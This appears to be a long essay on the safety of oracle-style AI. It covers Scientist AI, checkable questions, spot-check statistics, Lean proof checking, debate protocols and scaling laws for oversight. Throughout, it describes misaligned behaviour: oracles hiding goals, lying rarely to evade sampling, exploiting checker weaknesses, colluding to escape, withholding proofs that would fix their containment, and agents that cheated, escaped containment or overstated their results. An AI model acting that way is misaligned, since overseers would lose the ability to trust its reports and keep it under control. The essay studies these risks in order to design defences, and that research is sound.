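Even if developers can build a Scientist AI, training might produce something else. Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle that ignores its influence would make the same forecasts on historical data as one that would use its influence to make events more predictable. They think an oracle that ignores all the effects of its answers would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to make training more likely to produce one.

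A counterfactual oracle is asked about an imaginary world in which nobody reads its answer, but this doesn't guarantee that it will ignore the answer's effect on real readers. If your friends ask whether Harry Potter would beat Superman, the fight is imaginary, but you can still pick the answer that will impress them.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the world model keeps every plausible theory instead of settling on one, and that a theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to state and so gets less weight. Ten extra bits would divide its weight by 1,024. This argument is reasonable for the theories, which the system writes out explicitly. It applies much less clearly to the neural network that averages over them, because the network's parameters could contain a hidden goal that appears in no theory.

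They also argue that a network with limited computing power would lose accuracy if it used some of that power for plotting. But the loss could be very small if the network plotted on only one question in a million. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues accepted that a hidden goal in the parameters remains a concern. They require training to include enough questions about harm for coordinated lies to show up as errors. This precaution is useful if developers know which questions matter, but it would fail against a network that can tell training from real use.

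### Choosing experiments

Researchers often lack the data they need, so someone has to choose experiments, and choosing them looks like acting. Bengio and colleagues answer that the system can propose experiments without trying to change the world. It would estimate how much each experiment is likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right, and people would carry out or simulate the proposed experiments. LawZero's overview, *The Scientist AI* (2026), similarly separates a generator from a neutral estimator that checks it.

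In the drug example, the hospital would learn nothing from another trial on adults if both theories predict the same result. A trial on children would soon distinguish them, but if theory B is right, it would harm 40% of the children. The most informative experiment may therefore be too harmful to run. Bengio and colleagues would use the guardrail to reject such experiments, so the safety of a search for information depends on how well the guardrail recognises harm.

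Human review delays work much more in some fields than in others. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partially informative. A week of review adds about 2% to the length of a year-long trial. But if a program can run a thousand software experiments overnight, a person reviewing each one for ten minutes will need about four working weeks.

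Under the 2026 safety argument, the scaffold could run searches and other tools without a person approving each step, and pass the results to the predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of such a system to future work, but they warn that training the predictor itself on the results of its actions would bring back the pressure to influence the world.

### Turning an answerer into an agent

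Anyone who can use an answerer freely can make an agent out of it:

1. Describe a goal and the current situation, and ask what a capable agent would do next.
2. Carry out the answer.
3. Add the result to the description and ask again.

Bengio and colleagues themselves note that users could create this loop by accident. A finance ministry would come close to doing so if its officials asked every morning how to lower borrowing costs and then followed whatever answer they got. The answerer would still have no goals, but the officials would be pursuing theirs with a plan they could not fully judge.

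The proponents reply that the goal would at least be visible, and that a second copy of the system could act as a guardrail by checking each step. They add that technical measures are not enough without laws and international agreements.

The guardrail is more likely to fail in such a loop. Someone has to define the harm it checks for, and Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human goals. They accept an imperfect definition because they use it only in the guardrail and in their analysis, not as a target for training the predictor. But a loop that keeps proposing plans until one passes is searching for gaps in the definition. Even if each harmful plan has only a small chance of passing, the chance that at least one will pass grows with the number of proposals, as it does with repeated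 attempts to persuade a reader.

Even without a loop, people can use honest answers to do harm. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study contests between a defender and an attacker who may need help to work out their best strategies. They prove, for a broad class of contests, that if an AI's public advice always lets the defender find her best strategy, an attacker with at least as much computing ability can use it to find his. This holds whether or not the AI has goals, because the attacker uses the advice to pursue his own.

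### Whether it could keep up

The leading developers, by contrast, train their models heavily as agents. They reward the models for completing tasks, and so for the effects of their actions, which Scientist AI's rules forbid. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. The incidents are a good reason to want a system without goals, but they don't show that such a system could match the agents' abilities.

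Scientist AI's prospects look best in mathematics, where software can check a solution with negligible effort. Zitnik notes that AI methods have tightened the known bounds on some decades-old problems by proposing many solutions and scoring each one. Scientist AI could learn from checked proofs without receiving feedback about its effects on the world.

It is harder to see how the predictor would become as good as an agent at repairing a large program or running a laboratory, since an agent can improve by trying things and seeing what happens. Moonshot traced part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability to this kind of practice. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor can learn from records of past tool use while the scaffold takes the actions, but nobody has yet shown that this produces the same skill.

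Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, whereas an oracle that forecasts epidemics doesn't need to beat an agent at programming. Their short-term plan is therefore to adapt an existing leading model, which would give the guardrail much of the ability it needs. But such models have learned by imitating people and being rewarded for results, the two processes that Bengio blames for unwanted goals. The long-term plan avoids both by training a new system from scratch. That system would have to match the leading agents without the kind of practice that made them so capable.

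## Asking questions whose answers people can check

An oracle with hidden goals can mislead people only if they take its answers on trust. If they can confirm an answer, they have much less need to know what goals, if any, training has given the oracle. Premise 5 is false if enough of the valuable questions have checkable answers, meaning answers that take less ability to confirm than to find.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

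Suppose a school has to fit 40 exams into 10 time slots so that no pupil has two exams at once. There are 10⁴⁰ possible timetables, far too many to try. But anyone can check a finished timetable by looking at each pair of exams to see whether they share both a slot and a pupil. Forty exams form only 780 pairs, so at half a minute each, the school secretary could finish in six and a half hours. The secretary doesn't need to be good at making timetables, and the check works equally well whether a friend or an enemy made the timetable.

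NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" if someone supplies the right evidence. P is the subset of these problems that a computer can quickly solve without help. Most researchers believe that some NP problems are outside P, which would mean that solving them is harder than checking their answers, but nobody has proved it.

Even for problems like the timetable, it is often easy to check a solution but hard to check a claim that none exists. If the oracle reports that no timetable without clashes exists, the secretary has no timetable to look through. Claims that an answer is the best possible are hard to check too. A driver can measure a 90-kilometre route but can't tell from it whether a shorter one exists.

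An oracle can also do harm with an answer that passes the check. If a million timetables have no clashes, a misaligned oracle can pick whichever one suits it. The secretary checks only for clashes, so the school may discover too late that one group of pupils has all its hardest exams in two days.

### Choosing the questions

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advise overseers to prefer specific questions, with answers that people can check and understand and consequences that they can reverse. Some examples show what this rules out:

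| Requirement | A question that fails it | A safer question |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | How can we reduce deaths from heart disease? | Which of these 40 licensed drugs lowers blood pressure most in patients over 70? |
| Checkable | Will the pension system be solvent in 60 years? | Where is the arithmetic mistake in this year's pension accounts? |
| Reversible | Which virus should we release to kill malarial mosquitoes? | Which bed nets should we try in ten villages next season? |
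| Understandable | Which 900-page tax code would raise the most money? | Which exemption in the present code costs the most? |

A specific question leaves the oracle less freedom to decide what the overseers meant. When checking fails, reversibility helps only if people notice the harm while they can still undo it. They can take down a bad net, for example, but they can't recall a virus after it has been released.

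The safer questions are also less useful. A competent statistician could find the most expensive tax exemption in a few weeks, so having a machine answer that question would save time but hardly justify building a dangerous one. To deny premise 5, a designer needs questions that meet the requirements but that the overseers couldn't answer themselves.

### Spot checks

Even easy checks take time, and an oracle may answer thousands of questions. The 2012 paper's remedy is to check a random sample. If a fraction ε of all the answers is wrong, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen answers are all correct is

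(1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰.

If an oracle's error rate were above about 0.3%, overseers who verified 1,000 of its answers would find at least one error more than 95% of the time. If they find none, they can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%.

That is reassuring about honest mistakes, but much less so about lies. An oracle that lies once in every 10,000 answers would pass the same test with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the overseers would need to check about 30,000 answers. If each check took an hour, one person would need nearly sixteen years of full-time work. Mistakes are also likely to fall on both important and unimportant questions, whereas a misaligned oracle can save its one lie for the question where lying helps it most.

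The threat of being caught might still deter the oracle from lying. Suppose the overseers check one answer in ten and permanently switch off an oracle that they catch lying. Let G be what the oracle gains from an undetected lie and L what it loses if they switch it off. The oracle expects to gain from lying if 0.9G is greater than 0.1L, so it should tell the truth unless G is more than a ninth of L. These checks could prevent many small lies but not one that lets the oracle escape, so the overseers should check every answer with very high stakes and sample the rest.

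All these figures assume that the overseers could have checked any of the answers. If 50 of the questions are about the next century, the overseers can't include those answers in the sample, and finding no errors in the sample doesn't show whether they are true. The oracle must also be unable to predict which answers the overseers will check. Choosing the sample at random after all the answers are in mostly ensures this, provided that nobody quietly skips the expensive checks. If the oracle knew that its overseers never repeated a two-year drug trial, it could give false answers that only such a trial would expose.

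The checkers also have to be right. If they notice only half of the wrong answers they check, 1,000 checks that find no errors show only that the error rate is below about 0.6%.

### How software checks a proof

In mathematics, overseers don't need to sample, because a computer can check every step of every answer. Mathematicians normally leave out steps that an expert reader can fill in, but a formal proof includes them all. The most widely used system for the recent AI results is Lean, which works like this:

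1. Someone writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language, usually with definitions from Mathlib, a large library that human experts have vetted.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof, often using "tactics", programs that fill in routine steps.
3. Lean turns the result into a proof term, which spells out the whole argument in the system's basic logic.
4. The kernel, a small program that does nothing except check proof terms, accepts or rejects it.

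According to the Lean reference manual, a bug in a tactic does not threaten the system's soundness, because the kernel must still check whatever the tactic produces. The same is true when an AI writes the proof. The kernel checks the same steps whether the AI found the argument by luck or wanted to deceive people.

A proof checker also lets the oracle back a yes/no answer with evidence, which the answer itself has no room for. The oracle can give a proof of any length to a checker inside the box, and only the checker's one-bit verdict has to leave the box.

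People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers" a, b and c. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false.

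If a mistake makes the statement false, it does no harm, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure would make people look again. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. Suppose a hospital wants proof that the software in a drug pump never exceeds the safe dose, and an engineer enters the limit in grams instead of milligrams. The oracle could supply a valid proof that the software stays within that limit, even if the pump can deliver a fatal dose.

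Just reading the statement is sometimes a large job. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up around 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The Xena post says that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and that he thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. That is reasonable evidence if the system is honest, but a dishonest system might have altered a definition so that it could prove the theorem.

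### The proofs of October and November 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model. By Xena's count, the release contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The code does not always prove what the paper does. For around 38 of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader could wrongly assume that any paper with Lean code had been checked.

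The release included a proof of computer scientist Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. One example is dividing a class into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite sides. A standard method guarantees separating at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best possible division. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any more is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

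Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read the paper that night. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", cited irrelevant work, and relied on a strange recursive construction that was new to her. Aaronson thought almost nobody had yet understood any of the released proofs, but he was still "pretty sure" that this one was correct, and pointed to its Lean certificate.

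A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, produced it with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis says that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper. Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean.

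*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that a program called con-leche checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. A person reading one line a second, eight hours a day and 240 days a year, would need about two and a half years to read it. This is probably the clearest case so far of an answer that was very hard to find but quick to check.

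The statement was also short, and Mathlib already contained it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the system, published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) the next day, certifying the proof on four grounds. Experts had vetted the statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers by different programmers accepted the proof. Formal proofs show that two of those checkers cannot accept a false proof if ordinary set theory is sound.

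These precautions would matter more with a hostile oracle. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining weaknesses. He adds that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while authors had retracted several without one. The record is impressive, but it is weak evidence of Lean's security against a model trying to cheat, because nothing suggests that the models behind these results were doing so. Using several checkers helps much more, because the oracle would then need a single file that gets past programs written by different people in different languages.

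A Lean proof is also a computer program, and compiling it means running code that the oracle wrote. The Lean manual distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones that try to mislead. It lists "unaligned AI" among the riskiest cases, for which people should write the statement to be proved themselves on a trusted machine. A tool called Comparator then compiles the proof in a sandbox, exports it as plain data, and checks the data outside the sandbox, where no code from the proof can interfere.

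Overseers also need a computer and an operator they can trust. Anthropic had earlier asked the Xena author to look at 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Sutherland ran his checks on the Riemann proof with Anthropic's agent Claude Code, and an Anthropic model had helped to find that proof. Neither arrangement gives any reason to doubt the theorems, and many other people checked the Riemann proof. But an overseer who distrusted an oracle could not rely on its maker's computer or on a closely related model to report the result.

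### Whether a safe theorem oracle would be worth having

Some safety researchers accepted long ago that an oracle like this could be safe, but objected that it would be of little use. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, accepts that people might build a machine that safely reports which statements are provable, but its writers "can't see how to use that capability to save the world".

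One argument for this view is that researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they need. Most of their work goes into finding the right thing to prove, and once they have found it, they may not need the oracle. They could also ask the oracle to suggest theorems, but then it would be choosing the direction of their research, and they would be reading its ideas instead of a one-bit answer.

The results of 2026 show that the safe version can settle important questions. Mathlib contained the statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof, so overseers could have sent that exact statement to a sealed machine and received a one-bit answer to one of the most famous questions in mathematics.

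Still, much of the release supports the objection. The Unique Games Conjecture mostly implies limits on what people can do. The new method for multiplying whole numbers takes slightly fewer than n log n steps, which breaks a decades-old barrier, but with the exponent Aaronson gives, it saves less than one part in a trillion on numbers a trillion digits long, even if it has no extra overheads. He also points out that an earlier AI result had already established most of the Riemann hypothesis's consequences for number theory. People might also have reached some of these results themselves. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own milestone as rumours of the AI proof spread.

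Mathematicians also want to understand a proof, not just know that it is correct. Aaronson expects them to spend years rebuilding the ideas of the Riemann proof in a form they can explain, and Moshkovitz thought there was a lot to learn from the "aliens". To learn from the proof, they would have to read it, which would mean widening the narrow channel that made the oracle safe. The Riemann proof can be fully checked, but it fails the 2012 paper's requirement that people understand the answer.

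The objection seems weakest for software. An engineer programming a drug pump knows to prove that the pump never exceeds a certain dose, and the proof would be useful right away. A theorem oracle could also help verify operating systems, power station controls, or the software that confines the oracle itself. Whether this would save the world depends on what threatens it, but the oracle could be well worth running even if it didn't.

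A sealed theorem oracle can still influence people in one way, by withholding proofs. If it returns no proof, the statement may be false or too hard to prove, or the oracle may have chosen not to try. A misaligned oracle could prove a hundred theorems about prime numbers but withhold the one proof that would help people fix a flaw in its containment.

### When the answer is a piece of research

People can't check the answers to most valuable questions the way they can check a mathematical proof. If a ministry asks how to cut hospital waiting lists, it can recalculate the figures in the report it gets, but it has to judge the conclusions. AI research falls between these two cases because people can rerun an experiment on a computer and measure the result. They can also already compare models' reports with what the models achieved.

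Epoch AI gave models a task with a checkable answer in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asking them to invent a training method as good as a recent one devised by people. Two of the models had not seen the human method, and both failed despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results.

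Epoch AI knew how large a gain was possible, so it could see that 15% was a poor result. A company asking a new question wouldn't know what gain was possible. It could still measure the gain itself, which would protect it against an inflated number. But it would find it harder to notice that a model had tried the wrong things or had described a small improvement as the discovery of a general principle.

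*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports a similar outcome. Agents did all the engineering on two research questions whose answers were still unpublished, and the researchers who had already worked on those questions rejected both results. Their experience made them unusually good checkers. Overseers who consult an oracle because they can't do the research themselves will be worse at spotting errors in its answers.

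Neither study shows that a model meant to deceive anyone. Whether it did makes little practical difference to the person reading the report, and ordinary training may be enough to produce misleading reports without any hidden goal.

### Wrong answers that persuade

Developers often train models on the approval of human judges, who can approve only of what looks right to them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested the effects of this training on questions about long texts and on programming problems. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. The training made the models better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the judges had thought of and were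 harder to read than the programs the models wrote before the training.

With a few more hours, the judges would have caught many of these errors. But overseers questioning an oracle much more capable than they are may miss such errors however long they take. Persuasive errors also undermine the 0.3% bound from spot checks, which assumes that checkers recognize every error in the answers they check. Training on approval removes the mistakes that checkers notice and leaves the ones they miss, so checkers can end up finding no errors even though some remain.

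Developers can instead reward a model only for correct final answers, so a gullible judge can't raise its score. But Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that training on correctness alone can make a model's solutions to school mathematics problems harder to follow. They could reverse the effect by also rewarding correct solutions for convincing a weaker AI checker, and people under time pressure then became better at judging the solutions too.

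The problem persists in newer models. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 models that had learned to reason at length before answering. Most produced some reasoning that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, then gave their final answers in readable prose. A clear explanation at the end therefore does not guarantee that overseers have seen how the oracle reached its conclusion.

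A confident tone doesn't help people judge whether an answer is correct. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov et al., 2025), experts marked models' proofs for that year's United States mathematical olympiad. All but one of the models earned less than 5% of the marks, yet they consistently presented the problems as solved. Models have become far better at mathematics since then, but if no expert could check an answer, people would have only its tone to go by.

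### Advice from an oracle that may want you to lose

Researchers can study such advice safely in chess, because machines already play far better than any person and every game ends with a clear result. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes giving a player advice from either a friendly oracle, whose advice is meant to help the player win, or a hostile one, whose advice is meant to make the player lose. The player knows how likely each oracle is but not which one is advising, and the hostile oracle is likely enough that the player would do better to ignore all the advice than to follow all of it.

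Suppose you would win half your games alone, 95% by always following a friendly oracle and 5% by always following a hostile one. If 40% of oracles are friendly, following every suggestion would win you

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 5% = 41%,

so you would do better to ignore them. Now suppose you take only advice whose point you can see, such as a sacrifice that forces checkmate in three moves. You might then win 65% of games with a friendly oracle and 45% with a hostile one, for an average of 53%. With these invented figures, an adviser that is more likely than not to be your enemy is slightly better than none. Miller and colleagues want to find out what the real figures are, and how they change as the gap in skill grows or as players get longer messages and the chance to ask questions.

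The hostile oracle has to steer the game towards positions where a losing move looks good, because you would stop listening if it suggested obviously bad moves. For this it needs to know how people see a chessboard as well as how to play. The friendly oracle may have to recommend a weaker move that you will accept, since the best move may look absurd to you. It can't prove its good intentions by talking, because the hostile oracle can say all the same things. You therefore lose some of the oracle's usefulness even when it is friendly.

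Miller and colleagues would train the two oracles, the player they advise and an opponent, all of them AIs, through millions of games. The advised player would choose a move before hearing any advice and could then only keep it or switch to a move an oracle had suggested, so researchers could see exactly when the advice changed its move. It would be worse news if the player ignored every oracle with less than a 40% chance of being friendly than if it ignored only those below 20%. Researchers would have to exclude hopeless positions, because a player with nothing to lose would follow any oracle.

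Miller and colleagues published a design without results and hoped that someone else would build it. In 2023, members of the forum LessWrong tried a version with people instead of machines. Strong players advised a weaker one, and some of the advisers secretly tried to make the player lose. The group played far too few games to measure how much a careful player can gain from such advice.

Even a large trial would be easier for the overseers than many real questions. A chess position usually allows about 35 legal moves, so each suggestion carries only about five bits of information, and the player knows all the rules and finds out within hours who won. A player who loses after following a hostile oracle's advice can play again with a better idea of which advice to distrust. A government that follows bad advice about an epidemic will learn less from it, because it never sees what would have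 happened if it had acted differently.

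## Using other AI systems to check the answers

A chess player who can't tell whether an oracle is friendly could show its suggestion to a second oracle and ask what is wrong with it. Designers have proposed similar arrangements for answers that people can't check alone. These proposals deny premise 2, in the hope that overseers and their AI helpers will together be as capable as the oracle. Researchers call this approach scalable oversight because the helpers are supposed to improve along with the systems they check.

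### Comparing several oracles

The simplest method is to put the same question to several isolated oracles and compare their answers. Suppose a hospital asks two oracles which of 1,024 compounds is the most toxic to the liver. If each deliberately named a random wrong compound, they would agree only about once in a thousand times. To have its answer confirmed, an oracle has to guess the other's answer. The truth is a natural guess because each oracle can work it out without contacting the other. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for a choice that people can coordinate on without communicating, such as meeting at the clock in a railway station.

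But a false answer can also be a focal point. If both oracles know that the hospital has spent ten years developing one of the compounds, they can agree on the answer the hospital hopes to hear, that some other compound is the most toxic. Language models trained on people's approval may be especially prone to this. Two copies of the same model are likely to agree whether they are right or wrong, so their agreement is very weak evidence.

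Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) had five AI judges decide whether answers were correct and tested every possible jury of three. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%. If three judges that good had made mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 97% of the time. Nobody had asked these judges to deceive anyone, so oracles could agree on a false answer without any of them lying.

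Discarding every answer on which the oracles disagree gives each oracle a veto. Suppose a ministry is considering 20 road schemes and builds only those for which two oracles forecast similar benefits. A misaligned oracle could give honest forecasts for the ten schemes that serve its goals and false ones for the other ten. The ministry would drop those ten, and every forecast it acted on would be true. If it used three oracles and followed the majority, one dishonest oracle could no longer block an answer, but two could get a false one accepted. The ministry would do better to find out why the oracles disagree.

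### Letting two systems argue

In *AI safety via debate*, OpenAI researchers Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems check each other's answers. Both systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

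Suppose you ask two AI systems where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. You don't have to hear everything about both places, because each system picks the point it thinks will decide the matter. Similarly, a beginner can get a good idea of which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game and counting the score, without understanding the moves.

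Irving and colleagues compare debate to classes of problems in complexity theory. A judge working alone can settle problems in P. If one system supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can settle problems in NP. If a second system can attack that evidence, the judge can settle harder problems, and each further reply adds another level of difficulty. With enough rounds, a debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

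Counting primes shows how this works. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. Suppose Alice gives a figure that is one too high:

1. Alice says how many primes are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to her total.
2. At least one of the figures must be wrong, so Bob points to it.
3. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until only one number is left.
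4. The judge checks whether that number is prime.

This takes about 40 rounds, and the judge does nothing harder than addition and one test for primality.

The result is only an analogy for debates between real systems, because it assumes perfect players with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which an image classifier acted as the judge and had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The liar had to choose its false answer in advance and could not misreport a pixel. In a debate about tax policy, a system could lie about almost anything unless its opponent could show the judge the original figures.

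Overseers could hold a debate about every answer, or use debates only in training and afterwards ask for answers without one. The second option takes much less effort, but an oracle that can tell when nobody is judging it might then stop being honest. Debate also fails if the two systems cooperate. Like Hudson's competing forecasters, they might cooperate if both wanted to escape. They could argue convincingly over details while ignoring the flaw that matters.

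### Hiding an error in a long argument

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knows which half contains the error. Suppose instead that Alice claims the mathematician's 600-digit number, which is the product of two 300-digit primes, is prime. Both systems can tell with a quick test that she is wrong. But Alice can divide the possible factors into many ranges and claim that each one contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without factoring the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. So he will probably challenge a true claim and lose.

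This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which arose naturally in earlier experiments, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). An older protocol avoids this problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that an honest system could win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that used exponentially more. But the protocol requires the systems to write out their whole argument in a form that people could judge. An AI programmer, for example, would have to explain every part of its code in advance, instead of only the part that its critic questions.

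The 2025 protocol keeps the debate short by changing what Bob does:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely they are to be true.
3. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains if she is right and loses if the error is in the other direction. She therefore has to find Bob's error, instead of Bob having to find hers.

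Suppose Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into four ranges that seem equally likely to contain it. Bob says that exactly one of her four claims is false and that each has a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 75% is too low, her expected gain is

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.

She can't profit from a flaw that she can't find either, and Bob has already said that her argument as a whole is wrong.

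Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can compete successfully with Alice in this way, on average, with not much more computation than she uses. However, their bound on his computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. This factor is 4,096 for four claims and more than a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her argument into only a few claims at a time.

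An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every smaller question her argument raises. Her argument must also be stable, which means that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number, preferably small. For example, suppose 60 out of 90 studies find that a drug works. The majority would disappear if 15 of those 60, or a quarter, were flawed, so ρ is 4. If an argument instead has 90 steps that must all be right, a single error breaks it, so ρ is 90. Bob could defeat such an argument by slightly doubting every step, even if it were correct.

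The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable, whether they are true or false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is the right way to err when the final judgments come from people, whose opinions are imprecise. But the overseers still lose some true answers, which brings back part of the dilemma's second horn. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors later found and corrected the error. The corrected theorem still assumes that people judge the last small claim correctly.

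### Measuring the gap between checker and oracle

Overseers also need to know how far a checker can fall behind an oracle before it becomes useless. Chess players measure such gaps with Elo ratings. A player whose opponent is rated D points higher has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player can expect to score 50% against an equal, 24% against someone 200 points stronger, 9% at 400 points and 1% at 800.

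Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied these ratings to four games in which one side tries to catch or stop the other. They gave each language model one rating as an overseer and another as an evader, then compared both with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. They assumed that skill at a game rises in a straight line with general ability, except among very weak models, which can't play at all, and very strong ones, which may have nothing left to learn. The last column gives their estimates for an evader whose general rating is 400 points above the overseer's.

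| Game | What the overseer has to do | Whose skill rises faster with general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As villagers, identify a secret killer through discussion | Overseer's | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two systems is defending the right answer | Overseer's | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice sabotage hidden in a program | Evader's | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story told by another model | Overseer's | 9.4% |

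At this gap, a debate judge would gain almost nothing from listening, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. That high baseline helps make debate look by far the safest of the games, since an overseer who guessed in the others would hardly ever win.

The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of only 274 points, so Engels and colleagues had to extend their lines beyond the data to reach a 400-point gap. Their estimates also assume that overseers use the best number of checkers in a chain. Chatbot Arena measures which replies people like, which is not quite the same as ability. Researchers had simply instructed the evaders to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might be better at it.

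The sabotage results show how a fitted line can mislead. Stronger models won more often as saboteurs, but only because more of their sabotage worked. Overseers were no less likely to spot successful sabotage by a stronger model than by a weaker one. If future models also become better at hiding sabotage, overseers could do much worse than the line predicts. A designer should therefore use the study as a guide to measuring the gap for a particular oracle and its checkers, without relying on its percentages.

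### Chains of ever stronger checkers

If one checker is too weak for the oracle, overseers could use a chain of models. A model they trust would check a slightly stronger one, which would check the next, and so on up to the oracle. Every check has to succeed, so the probability that the chain works is the product of the probabilities for each step.

Suppose checking is easier than evading, so that a checker wins 91% of the time against an equally able evader. This is a 400-point advantage. Suppose also that each extra point of general ability adds one point to both skills, and that the oracle is 800 points above the model that the overseers trust. The formula used by Engels and colleagues gives these results:

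| Steps | Gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 5 | 160 | 80% | 33% |

Four steps are very slightly better than five, and adding more would lower the chance of success further, but the chain in this example still fails two times out of three. If the checker has no advantage, a single check succeeds 1% of the time and two steps only 0.8%. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best in this case, so a chain is only worth building for tasks in which checking is easier than evading.

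The chance of at least one failure also grows with each new generation of models. If the checks on each generation had a 95% chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them had succeeded would drop below half after 14 generations.

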